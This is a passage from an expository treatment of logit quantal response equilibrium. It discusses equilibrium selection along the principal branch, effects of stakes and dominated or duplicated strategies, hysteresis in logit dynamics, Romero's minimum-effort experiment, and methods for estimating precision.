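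When p = 0.3, q = 0.65 and c = 0.25, the product of losses is 0.061 at (1, 1) and 0.049 at (0, 0), so (1, 1) is risk dominant, but the principal branch leads to (0, 0). If Column's payoffs are four times as large (c = 1), the branch leads to (1, 1). The entries below are the probabilities of the first action.

| λ | Row, c = 0.25 | Column, c = 0.25 | Row, c = 1 | Column, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
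| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Against a player who chooses evenly, Row does better with the second action and Column with the first, so at low precision they lean in opposite directions. When their stakes are equal, Column's probability of choosing the first action reaches 65% at λ = 3.10, which makes Row indifferent. Beyond that, both move toward the first action. When Column has little at stake, its probability of choosing the first action never exceeds 52%, so Row keeps moving toward the second. At λ = 5.65, Row's probability of choosing the first action has fallen to 30%, which makes Column indifferent, and Column soon moves toward the second action too.

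One can find the approximate boundary between the two outcomes from the equilibrium conditions, which here are

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\lambda(y-q),\qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\lambda c(x-p).$$

Eliminating λ gives

$$(y-q)\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=c(x-p)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Near one half, the log odds of x are about 4(x − 1/2). Let X, Y, P and Q be the distances of x, y, p and q from one half. The equation becomes Y(Y − Q) = cX(X − P), and completing the squares turns it into

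$$\Big(Y-\frac Q2\Big)^2-c\Big(X-\frac P2\Big)^2=\frac{Q^2-cP^2}{4}.$$

This is a hyperbola, which has two separate pieces. When the right side changes sign, the pieces meet and reconnect the other way, so the piece that contains uniform play leads to a different equilibrium. The change occurs at Q² = cP². If p and q are on opposite sides of one half, this means

$$q=\frac12-\sqrt c\left(p-\frac12\right).$$

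(If they are on the same side, the crossing is at a negative λ and has no effect.) The branch leads to (1, 1) for q below this boundary and to (0, 0) for q above it.

With p = 0.3 and c = 0.25, the approximate boundary is q = 0.6, very close to the 0.6005 from Zhang's exact calculation, and q = 0.65 is clearly on the (0, 0) side. Zhang repeats the calculation for normal, Cauchy and other kinds of noise and finds that the choice makes little difference. In a related model, Harsanyi's logarithmic game, the selected equilibrium is exactly the one with the larger sum of the square roots of the players' losses from deviating. In the example, the sums are 1.01 for (1, 1) and 1.08 for (0, 0). Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant can reverse the ranking of these sums, but not of the products in risk dominance, because it multiplies both products equally.

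This dependence on c reflects an assumption about people. In standard utility theory, rescaling a player's payoffs changes nothing, so we can't say that one player has more at stake than another. Giving both players the same λ treats their payoffs as comparable. If payoffs are money and both players come from the same population, it may be reasonable to expect the one with less at stake to choose more randomly. But since larger payoffs have the same effect as higher precision, the selected equilibrium also depends on whether the players are equally precise.

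### What other noise models imply

Friedman and Mauersberger studied the same problem without assuming the logit formula. They allow any noisy response function that meets some standard conditions, as long as both players use the same one, it depends only on payoff differences, and it treats the actions alike. The player whose two actions differ more in expected payoff must then choose the better action more often than the other player does. This ranking, together with the requirement that each player favours the better action, confines the equilibria to a few polygons in the square of possible (x, y).

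The logit equilibria must lie inside the polygons. If the polygons connect uniform play to only one Nash equilibrium, the principal branch has to end there. This happens at (1, 1) when

$$p+q<1\quad\text{and}\quad q+cp<\frac{1+c}{2},$$

and at (0, 0) when both inequalities are reversed. Friedman and Mauersberger note that Zhang and Hofbauer reached the same conditions by a different method. The first inequality is risk dominance. The second has a simple meaning too: at low precision x + y is approximately 1 + λ[(1 + c)/2 − q − cp]/4, so the inequality says that x + y starts by rising.

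With equal stakes, the two inequalities are the same, and Zhang's proof is short. If the branch crossed the line x + y = 1, the players' log odds there would be equal and opposite, so y − q and x − p would add up to zero, which requires p + q = 1. So when p + q is below 1, the branch starts above the line and cannot cross it, and (1, 1) is the only Nash equilibrium on that side.

Every case settled by these conditions selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which could give the impression that Turocy was right after all. But they leave a gap exactly where the disagreement lies. For p = 0.3 and c = 0.25 the possibilities are:

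| q | Risk dominance | Selected under any symmetric noise | Logit branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.55 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | (1, 1) | not settled | (1, 1) |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | (1, 1) | not settled | (0, 0) |
| above 0.70 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

### Comparison with the tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten had their own way of following a path to an equilibrium, the tracing procedure. Players start with fixed prior beliefs about one another and best-respond to them. The procedure then gradually replaces the priors with the strategies that the players actually use, and it follows the resulting equilibria until the priors have no weight left. The logit branch has a similar structure. One can rescale a player's objective from the first section to

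$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{expected payoff})+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{entropy}),$$

so that the weight moves from entropy to payoffs as λ rises. Turocy's 2005 paper points out this analogy.

In coordination games of the kind above, the tracing procedure always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium because of where it starts. Harsanyi and Selten suppose that each player's initial belief about the probability of the other's first action is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that the player best-responds to that belief. Row then chooses the first action with probability 1 − q, and Column with probability 1 − p. In the example, these are 0.35 and 0.70. Row prefers the first action when Column's probability is above 0.65, and Column prefers it when Row's is above 0.30, so both prefer it from the start and the procedure stays at (1, 1). The stakes c do not affect this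 result. The logit branch instead starts from an even split, where the players prefer different actions, and its outcome depends on their stakes.

### Games with more actions

In symmetric coordination games with any number of actions, suppose some action is the unique best response whenever it is the opponent's most common action, even by a tiny margin. Zhang proves that the principal branch then leads to everyone choosing that action. Once the action becomes the most common, it is also the best response, so it stays the most common. This argument works for a wide class of noisy responses.

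Without that condition, the branch can be hard to predict. Zhang gives a symmetric game with these payoffs to the row player:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&0&2\\0&5&3\\2&3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal branch, which Zhang computed with Gambit, ends at the second action. The first action is the best response whenever the opponent chooses it at least half the time, a property that generalises risk dominance and that many other selection theories use. The third action is the best response to uniform play, and at λ = 0.5 it is still the most common, at 39%. Against the third action, the second earns 3 and the first only 2, so the third's popularity makes the second more attractive than the first, and the second eventually overtakes both.

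### Adding a dominated strategy

A strictly dominated strategy gives a lower payoff than some other strategy, whatever the opponent does. Adding one to a game can change which Nash equilibrium the principal branch reaches, even though the set of Nash equilibria stays the same because no player uses a strictly dominated strategy in equilibrium.

Zhang starts with a symmetric coordination game in which the first action is risk dominant, and adds a third:

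$$\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\1&4\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}5&2&0\\1&4&7\\0&2&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second action pays more than the third in every column. These are the probabilities along the two branches:

| λ | First action, original game | First, second and third actions, enlarged game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.19, 0.55, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10, 0.77, 0.13 |
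| 2 | 1.00 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |

At low precision, players often choose the third action by mistake. Against it, the second action earns 7 and the first earns nothing, so players shift to the second action. By the time the third action has become rare, nearly all players choose the second.

The branch must end at an equilibrium where the first and third actions have probability zero. Let a and d be the probabilities of the first and third actions. The third action's payoff exceeds the first's by 6d − 5a. This is positive at uniform play, so d rises above a as soon as λ is positive. If d equaled a at some positive λ, the third action's payoff would exceed the first's by a, and the logit rule would make d larger than a, a contradiction. So d exceeds a along the whole branch. In the limit d is zero because the third action is dominated, so a must be zero as well.

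Zhang generalizes this example by proving that, in any two-player symmetric game, adding a single suitably chosen, strictly dominated strategy can make the branch select any strict symmetric Nash equilibrium.

### Duplicating a strategy

An even smaller change can have the same effect. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) gives the example of a coordination game that Goeree and Holt had used in experiments. Each player gets 90 cents if they match on L and 180 if they match on H. Column also has a safe option, S, which pays Column 40 whatever Row does. If Column takes it, Row gets x from L and nothing from H. Column does not play S in any Nash equilibrium.

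With x = 160, the principal branch leads to H. If S appears twice in Column's list, as S₁ and S₂ with identical payoffs, the branch leads to L. At λ = 0.01, with payoffs in cents, Row already chooses H 55% of the time with one safe option but only 41% with two. Duplicating an action doubles its weight in the logit formula at every λ. At λ = 0, where Column plays each listed action equally often, Column plays safe a third of the time with one safe option and half the time with two. This makes L more attractive to Row, because L is Row's best reply to a safe choice.

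Hilbe proves that no smooth response function can fix this. His result covers any rule that assigns a score to each of Row's strategies, such as its predicted probability. If such a rule depends differentiably on the payoffs and ignores duplicated columns, it gives the highest score to a strictly dominated strategy in at least one game.

To see why, suppose a column appears three times, and raise one of Row's payoffs slightly in the third copy. Raising it in the second copy as well leaves the same list of distinct columns, so a rule that ignores duplicates must give the same scores in both cases. Changing the second copy therefore has no first-order effect on the scores. The same is true of the other two copies, so changing all three at once, which is equivalent to changing the original column, has no first-order effect either. The scores then cannot depend on Row's payoffs at all, and such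 a rule would sometimes give the highest score to a dominated strategy.

The theorem applies to logit predictions at a finite λ, but not to the selected Nash equilibrium, which jumps as payoffs change and so is not a differentiable function of them. Duplicate actions need not affect a selection rule that uses only the Nash equilibria, as risk dominance does in the two-action games above. They do affect the logit branch, because it passes through low precisions, where every listed action influences the choice probabilities, before reaching its limit.

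### Whether people are sensitive to the same changes

This sensitivity may be an advantage in a description of how people behave, though it would be a serious defect in a theory of ideally rational choice. Zhang cites a 1990 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which strictly dominated strategies influenced which equilibrium subjects reached, even though those strategies were never part of the outcome. In the game with the safe option, low values of x favoured coordination on H, as the logit model predicts, although x has no effect on the pure Nash equilibria. Hilbe adds that a second safe option could plausibly push people toward L by making it a focal point, since both safe options point to it.

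There is also some evidence that people move along the branch toward higher λ. According to Zhang's review of earlier experiments, estimates of λ usually rise as subjects gain experience with a game. If play starts out close to random and becomes steadily more precise, the actions that are popular early on can determine which equilibrium it reaches. This account works only up to a turning point, where players would have to become less precise to continue along the branch.

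These findings support the general claim that irrelevant-looking options affect people's choices, but they do not establish that people respond to a duplicated or dominated strategy by the amount the logit formula implies. In a laboratory, the instructions fix the list of actions, so researchers can at least compute the branch and test it. Outside the laboratory, as Hilbe argues, the researcher decides whether two similar options count as one action or two, and that decision alone can determine which equilibrium the branch selects.

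## Stability, sudden jumps and hysteresis

The principal branch describes players who start at uniform play and become steadily more precise. Players with a different history may be at another equilibrium, as long as it is stable, meaning that their own adjustments return them to it after a small disturbance.

### Logit dynamics

Suppose a large population plays the symmetric two-action game. Each member reconsiders at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and then chooses by the logit rule, given what the others are doing. Let x be the share choosing A and r(x) the logit response to it. Among those who reconsider at any moment, a share x was choosing A before and a share r(x) chooses it afterwards, so

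$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r(x)-x.$$

This equation defines the logit dynamics. With more actions or several populations, it becomes dx/dt = F(x, λ) − x. In every case, the shares stop changing exactly at the logit equilibria.

In the two-action game, x rises where the response curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. With three equilibria, the curve starts above the diagonal, crosses below it at the lowest equilibrium, back above it at the middle one, and below it again at the highest. So x moves toward the lowest and highest equilibria from both sides, making them stable, and away from the middle one, which is unstable. Gavin and colleagues proved this only in the limit of infinite λ and checked it numerically at finite values, but the crossing argument applies to every λ with three equilibria.

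Near an equilibrium, a small deviation grows at the rate λm·x(1 − x) − 1. In the coordination game where A's advantage is 3x − 2, with λ = 4, this rate is −0.72 at the upper equilibrium (97.6% choosing A), so deviations shrink, and +1.16 at the middle one (76.5%), so they grow.

The middle equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each stable equilibrium. At λ = 4, a population with more than 76.5% choosing A moves to 97.6%, and one below 76.5% moves to 0.03%. The boundary falls as λ grows, so the upper basin widens. Uniform play is always in the lower basin, so the principal branch ends with everyone choosing B. A population that has reached 90%, through an agreement or because payoffs were once more favourable to A, will stay with A.

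Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, proved that in every population game, each strict Nash equilibrium is the limit of a curve of logit equilibria that are stable when λ is high enough, whether or not the principal branch leads to it. When λ is low enough, the logit dynamics converge to a single equilibrium from every starting point.

### Two players, and cycles with three actions

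With two players and two actions each, let P be the product λ²AB·x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) from the fold condition. Small deviations from an equilibrium grow at rates −1 ± √P, so the equilibrium is stable when P is below 1 and unstable when P is above 1. In matching pennies, P is negative, so √P is imaginary and play spirals into the equilibrium.

Play in such games cannot cycle. Each of the two equations contributes −1 to the rate at which areas expand, so any region of starting points shrinks under the dynamics. The region inside a closed cycle would keep its area, so no closed cycle can exist. Yang and colleagues used a similar argument to prove convergence for Q-learning, which Kianercy and Galstyan had asserted without proof. Potential games do not cycle either, however many actions they have. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) showed in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that under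 Q-learning the potential plus weighted entropy rises until play stops changing, so play cannot return to an earlier point.

In other games with three or more actions, even a unique equilibrium may be unstable. An equilibrium with index −1 is always unstable, because a negative det J means that deviations grow in at least one direction, but an index of +1 does not guarantee stability. Cianfanelli and Como give the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and γ for a tie, with γ between 0 and 1. Uniform play is the only logit equilibrium at every λ, because in any other profile the ranking of the actions by payoff would differ from their ranking by popularity, and the logit rule requires the two to match.

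A small deviation from uniform play rotates from rock toward paper, then scissors, then rock, and its size grows at the rate λγ/3 − 1. With γ = 0.5, the deviation dies out if λ is below 6. If λ is above 6, it grows, and the population moves away from its only equilibrium and ends up in a permanent cycle. This change from a stable equilibrium to a cycle is a Hopf bifurcation, and it doesn't change the number of equilibria. Hommes and Ochea, in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, showed that stable cycles arise in this way in three-strategy games, whereas stable cycles do not arise generically in the replicator dynamics, the standard model of imitation. An earlier version of their paper, *Multiple Steady States, Limit Cycles and Chaotic Attractors in Evolutionary Games*, also includes a four-strategy game that becomes chaotic under a weighted form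 of the logit dynamics.

Stability also depends on when players revise their choices. With γ = 0 the game is zero-sum, and deviations die out at every λ if players revise at different moments. If all players revise at once each round, a small deviation is multiplied by λ/√3 from one round to the next, so it grows once λ exceeds about 1.73. *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics* (Umezuki, 2018) finds an attracting loop around the equilibrium in a discrete-time model, as well as a cycle that repeats every three rounds.

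### What happens when precision changes slowly

In the coordination game with advantage 3x − 2, 99.3% of players choose A at the upper equilibrium when λ = 5. If λ falls slowly from there, play follows the upper branch to the fold at λ = 3.11, where 87.8% choose A. At the fold, the stable equilibrium meets the unstable one and both vanish. Just below this value of λ, the only equilibrium has about 0.2% choosing A, so the population moves there.

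The move can be slow, because just past a fold the response curve is so close to the diagonal that players hardly change what they do. At λ = 3, the share of players choosing A takes about 15 units of time to fall from 95% to 50%, and it spends most of that time between 95% and 82%. An observer could mistake this slow decline for an equilibrium.

Raising λ back to 5 does not restore the old state. The population is now on the principal branch, which has no fold in this game, so it stays near zero at every higher λ. This dependence of the current equilibrium on past changes is called hysteresis.

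In other games play can jump back, but at a different precision. In the S-shaped curve from the section on unequal players, Row's probability of choosing the first action rises slowly to 77% as λ increases to 12.09, then jumps to nearly 100%. When λ falls again, the probability stays high until λ = 1.81, where it drops from 85% to 55%. Between those two precisions, λ alone does not determine which equilibrium the players are at. The middle part of the curve belongs to the principal branch but is unstable, so a computer can trace it even though a population would not stay on it.

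### Separate precisions and the gain from being less rational

If Row and Column have different precisions, the equilibria form a surface above a plane with one axis for each player's precision. Wolpert and colleagues plotted this surface for the battle of the sexes. It has folds, so some pairs of precisions have three equilibria and others have one. If play starts on the top sheet with both precisions at 5 and Row's precision falls toward 0, play reaches the edge of the sheet, where Column's expected payoff changes abruptly.

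Multiplying all the payoffs by −1 produces a new surface. On one sheet of this surface, Row's payoff rises when Row's own precision falls, because Column responds to Row's less precise play in a way that benefits Row.

A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose Row always gets 0.1 more from Up than from Down, and 3 more if Column chooses Left. Column gets 10(0.6 − x) more from Left than from Right, where x is the probability that Row chooses Up, and Column's precision is 1. If Row's precision is 20, Row chooses Up 88% of the time, Column chooses Left only 6% of the time, and Row's expected payoff is 0.26. If Row's precision is 0, Row chooses Up half the time, Column chooses Left 73% of the time, and Row's expected payoff is 2.24. Row loses only 0.1 by choosing Down, but choosing Down more often makes Column more likely to choose Left, which is worth 3 to Row.

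Wolpert and colleagues treat a fall in precision as a proportional tax, since scaling down a player's payoffs has the same effect on behaviour. They found paths along which tax rates rise gradually from zero and then return to zero, with each small step raising both players' expected payoffs, so both are better off once the taxes are gone. From every starting point tried, the discounted total payoff was lower when the players set their own rates independently than when a planner chose the steps or the players bargained over them.

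These paths depend on the assumption that players move to any equilibrium close to the current one. Wolpert and colleagues do not check whether that equilibrium is stable, and a population following the logit dynamics would leave an unstable sheet after the slightest disturbance. They do warn that near the edge of a sheet, a small shock can make play jump to another sheet, and that restoring the original precisions does not return play to the first sheet.

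### A temporary tax in a population of Q-learners

Yang and colleagues study a case in which the players adjust by Q-learning. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what every action pays and chooses among the actions by the logit rule. In continuous time, for two actions, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\left[\text{advantage of the first action}-\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right].$$

The first term in the bracket moves play toward the better action, and the second moves it toward an even split. The two balance exactly at a logit equilibrium. Yang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable if Row's probability moves away from one half along the curve of equilibria as Row's precision rises and Column's stays fixed.

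In their example, Row gets 10 and Column gets 2 if both choose the first action, and Row gets 5 and Column gets 4 if both choose the second. If they choose different actions, neither gets anything. Column's precision stays at 0.5. Row's precision is 1 without a tax and 1 − α with a tax at rate α. Play starts near the second equilibrium. Solving the equilibrium conditions as the tax rises to 80% and then disappears gives the following path.

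| Tax on Row | Row's precision | Row's probability of the first action | Column's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 20%, rising | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 33%, rising | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 34%, rising | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0 again | 1 | 0.997 | 0.73 |

The original equilibrium vanishes at a tax of about 34%, so the 80% that Yang and colleagues use is far more than necessary. The tax works only if Column's precision is low. A heavily taxed Row chooses almost evenly. Column prefers the second action against an even split, and so chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^λ), where λ is Column's precision. Row prefers the first action only if this probability is above 1/3, so Column's precision must be below ln 2, or 0.69. Above that, the same tax would leave both players at the second action.

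The new equilibrium has the higher total payoff. Row's expected pre-tax payoff rises from 4.2 to 7.3, but Column's falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for every two-player, two-action coordination game in which exactly one pure Nash equilibrium has the highest total payoff, unless both players lose more by deviating from the other equilibrium. In that case, no sequence of changes in precision can move play to the better equilibrium. In the game with advantage 3x − 2, for example, each player gets 4 if everyone chooses A and 2 if everyone chooses B, but a player loses only 1 by deviating from the first equilibrium and 2 by deviating from the second. A temporary tax can therefore destroy coordination on A in this game but cannot create it.

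A second theorem covers coordination games in which the highest total payoff is at neither pure equilibrium. In these games, there is a stable logit equilibrium with a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium, and a sequence of changes in precision leads to it. In one example, the best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff slightly above 1, while making Row very precise and Column almost random raises the total to about 1.5. This gain lasts only while the precisions stay at their new values.

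A temporary fall in precision can also leave every player much worse off. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that for any number M, such a fall multiplies every player's eventual payoff by at least M in some potential games and divides it by at least M in others. The outcome depends on the shape of the equilibrium surface, so a policymaker would have to know the payoffs and precisions quite well beforehand. The tax version also requires that people respond to scaled-down payoffs as if they had become less precise, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for that prediction.

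### A full loop in the cost of effort

A change in relative payoffs can move a population in either direction, including in games where a change in precision cannot. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, works this out for the minimum-effort game with N players and two effort levels. If each of the others chooses high effort with probability σ, the advantage of high effort is D(σ^(N−1) − c), where c is again the cost per unit of effort and D is the difference between the two levels. Solving the equilibrium condition for the cost gives

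$$c=\sigma^{N-1}-\frac{1}{\lambda D}\ln\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}.$$

Each σ is an equilibrium at exactly one cost. If the cost always fell as σ rose, each cost would have one equilibrium. Romero shows that the curve bends into an S, with two folds, once

$$\lambda>\Big(\frac{N}{N-1}\Big)^{N}\frac1D.$$

For two players this is the familiar 4/D. Romero's experiment used groups of four and efforts of 6 and 1.5 dollars, so the threshold was about 0.70 per dollar. With λ = 2 per dollar, the folds are at costs of 0.11 and 0.53, and the loop looks like this:

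| Cost c | Probability of high effort, cost rising | Probability of high effort, cost falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

High effort collapses when the cost rises above 0.53 and returns only when the cost falls below 0.11. At c = 0.5, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at 91%, so high effort is stable, but a modest loss of confidence would end it.

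### Romero's experiment

Romero tested for hysteresis with 128 students at Purdue University, in 32 groups of four that stayed together for 60 rounds. The cost of effort changed in small steps between −0.05, where high effort is the dominant choice, and 1.05, where low effort is. It went from low to high and back to low in half of the groups, and from high to low and back to high in the other half. After each round, subjects learned only whether everyone in their group had chosen high effort.

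Every group played three rounds at a cost of 0.5 as the cost moved away from its starting value, and three more as it moved back. The last column gives the share of these rounds in which all four group members chose high effort.

| Sessions | Rounds | Direction of the cost | Individuals choosing high effort | Groups reaching high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–high–low | 16–18 | rising | 88% | 85% |
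| Low–high–low | 45–47 | falling | 71% | 56% |
| High–low–high | 19–21 | falling | 35% | 13% |
| High–low–high | 45–47 | rising | 72% | 69% |

Play at a given cost depended on the costs that groups had faced before. When the cost first got to 0.5, groups reached high effort 85% of the time if it had risen to that level and 13% if it had fallen to it (p < 0.001). In the groups that began with a high cost, the rate rose from 13% to 69% when the cost returned to 0.5 after a period of low costs. In the groups that began with a low cost, it fell from 85% to 56%, though the statistical evidence for this drop was weaker (p = 0.045).

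Two earlier experiments that Romero describes also suggest hysteresis. Weber (2006) found that groups of twelve could coordinate on high effort if they had grown gradually from a smaller size, but never did so if they started with twelve. Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that effort remained higher after a temporary bonus ended than it had been before the bonus.

The logit loop explains the direction of these effects but not all of Romero's numbers. At a cost of 1.05, the model has only one equilibrium, with low effort, so what happened earlier should not affect how groups behave when the cost then falls to 0.5. But groups that had once succeeded at low costs reached high effort 56% of the time, compared with 13% for groups without that experience. People seem to have remembered that their group could reach high effort.

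Subjects also kept choosing high effort for longer than the model allows. At a cost of 0.99, 66% of subjects in the low–high–low sessions still chose it. High effort would pay 6 cents if all four players chose it and lose $4.44 if even one did not, while low effort guaranteed 2 cents. A high-effort equilibrium at that cost would require a λ of about 200 per dollar.

The experiment also does not distinguish the logit model from other explanations. Both effort levels are Nash equilibria at every cost between 0 and 1, so any theory in which groups stick to what worked before predicts a difference at a cost of 0.5. A sharper test would estimate λ from separate data, compute the costs at which the folds should occur, and check whether groups switch there.

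## Estimating precision when several equilibria are possible

Researchers need an estimate of λ to tell whether people are in the range with one equilibrium or the range with several. They can't observe λ, so they infer it from choices, usually by one of two methods. Both methods assume that people play a logit equilibrium, but only the first requires researchers to compute it.

### Maximum likelihood and observed payoffs

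Suppose players in role i chose action j a total of n_ij times, and let π_ij be the probability of that choice at some point on the curve of logit equilibria. The log-likelihood of the data at that point is

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\ln \pi_{ij}.$$

The first method, maximum likelihood, follows the curve and takes the λ of the point where this sum is highest. Every branch is a candidate in principle, but many applications search only the principal branch, whose starting point is always known. Bland and Turocy note that this may be sensible when behaviour is noisy, since the best fit is then likely to be on that branch. But one has to know roughly how large λ is before relying on this argument. Searching all branches can also be hard in large games, because even deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete.

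Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced the second method in 2005 for auctions. It computes each action's expected payoff against the other players' observed choice frequencies. It then fits the logit rule to these payoffs, treating them as fixed, as if each player faced an ordinary decision problem. If play is at a logit equilibrium, the observed frequencies approach the equilibrium probabilities as the data accumulate, so the computed payoffs approach the ones players expected.

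With the payoffs fixed, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is the total payoff from the observed choices minus the total that the logit rule predicts. The estimate is therefore the λ at which the two totals are equal. If the players earned less than they would have by choosing at random, the estimate is zero.

### When play is not on the principal branch

In the coordination game where A's advantage is 3x − 2, 97.6% of players choose A at the upper equilibrium when the true precision is 4. On the principal branch this share never exceeds 50%, so uniform play fits best, and maximum likelihood along that branch gives λ = 0. This estimate implies that players choose at random, even though they have coordinated almost perfectly. The same error occurs in every symmetric two-action coordination game with unbalanced payoffs, because the principal branch and the other equilibria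 lie on opposite sides of 50%.

The second method gets this case right. When 97.6% choose A, A's payoff is 0.93 higher than B's and the log odds of choosing A are 3.71, so λ is 3.71/0.93, or about 4. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) point out in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this method needs no assumption about which equilibrium the players select. Its drawback is that errors in the observed frequencies carry over into the payoffs.

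With few observations, those errors can be serious. Here are the estimates from 20 choices in the same game:

| Choices of A out of 20 | Observed advantage of A | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 13 | −0.05 | 0 |

The estimate rises as the number of players choosing A falls from 17 to 14 out of 20, because A's observed advantage shrinks faster than the log odds. At 13, A looks worse than B, and the estimate drops to zero. Maximum likelihood over all branches would instead give infinite precision at 13, because the closest equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, where players choose A with probability two thirds.

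Both methods fail if the data mix two equilibria. Suppose half of the groups are at the upper equilibrium and half at the lower one, and the researcher pools them. The overall share choosing A is 48.8%. This share is a logit equilibrium at λ = 0.09, so both methods return 0.09 instead of the true value, 4. Computing frequencies and payoffs separately for each group avoids the problem, but leaves fewer observations for estimating each payoff.

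A search can also go wrong when the data do lie on the principal branch. In the S-shaped example from the section on unequal players, suppose play is at the upper equilibrium at λ = 3. A program that only raises λ stays on the lower part of the curve until λ = 12.09 and then jumps to the upper part. The point just after the jump fits best among those it visits, so it reports a precision of about 12.1, four times the true value. Path-following by arc length avoids this error.

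In balanced coordination games, an even split is an equilibrium at every λ. Bland and Turocy observe that a path-following program usually continues straight through a pitchfork bifurcation, so it stays at the even split, where every λ fits the data equally well.

### The estimates from 1995

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ to experiments by Lieberman, O'Neill, Rapoport and Boebel, and Ochs. For the Ochs game, they estimated λ separately for four blocks of rounds to see how it changed with experience. Bland and Turocy reproduced those estimates and added others obtained with the second method. Precision is measured per 1982 US cent.

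| Rounds | Share choosing Up | Share choosing Left | λ by maximum likelihood | λ from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | ∞ | 0 |

The maximum likelihood estimates end higher than they began, but they fall before they rise, and the infinite estimate at the end comes from only four rounds. In those rounds the two methods disagree as much as possible. Maximum likelihood selects the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 20% because the observed frequencies are not far from it. The second method gives zero because both roles chose the lower-paying action more often (Down for Row, Right for Column), and so earned slightly less than they would have by choosing at random.

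None of these experiments can show whether higher precision creates new equilibria. Lieberman, O'Neill, and Rapoport and Boebel used zero-sum games, which have only one logit equilibrium at every λ. The Ochs game also has only one at every λ.

Bland and Turocy also compared the methods on simulated auctions. Two bidders each had one of six possible values for an object and bid between 0 and 6. In one version, the values were slightly higher than in the other. With a true λ of 16, the median estimate from observed payoffs was 12.9 in the low-value version and 15.0 in the high-value one, while maximum likelihood gave 16.1 and 16.2. A researcher using observed payoffs could therefore wrongly conclude that bidders were less precise when values were low.

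In coordination games, the second method can give a much lower estimate than maximum likelihood when the two roles behave differently. Suppose two players get 2 each for matching on the first action and 1 each for matching on the second. If Row always chooses the first action and Column does so half the time, maximum likelihood fits the average of 75% and gives λ = 0.88. The second method gives only 0.24, because Column earns 2 more from the first action than from the second but still chooses it only half the time. If such differences are sampling noise, the second method underestimates people's precision and so makes them look further from the range with several equilibria.

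### Whether λ carries over to other games

An estimate of λ from one game would be most useful if it also applied to other games. One could then estimate λ in a game with a single equilibrium and use it to predict how many equilibria a coordination game has.

The evidence that the distribution of shocks stays the same across games and treatments is mixed. Haile and colleagues list some of it. Capra and colleagues (1999) explained behaviour across several versions of the traveler's dilemma, a pricing game, with one distribution. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the hypothesis that the distribution stayed the same across treatments in auctions, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games.

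Payoff scale complicates estimates of precision. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* found little support for the logit model's predictions about scale, and reports that a version with differences between players fits significantly better. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable when stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. They argue that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars.

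They suggest replacing the logit rule in such cases with a power rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff, which must be positive, raised to some power. Multiplying every payoff by 10 then leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so raising all payoffs in proportion never creates an equilibrium. Under the logit rule, larger stakes can change the number of equilibria by taking a coordination game past its critical precision.

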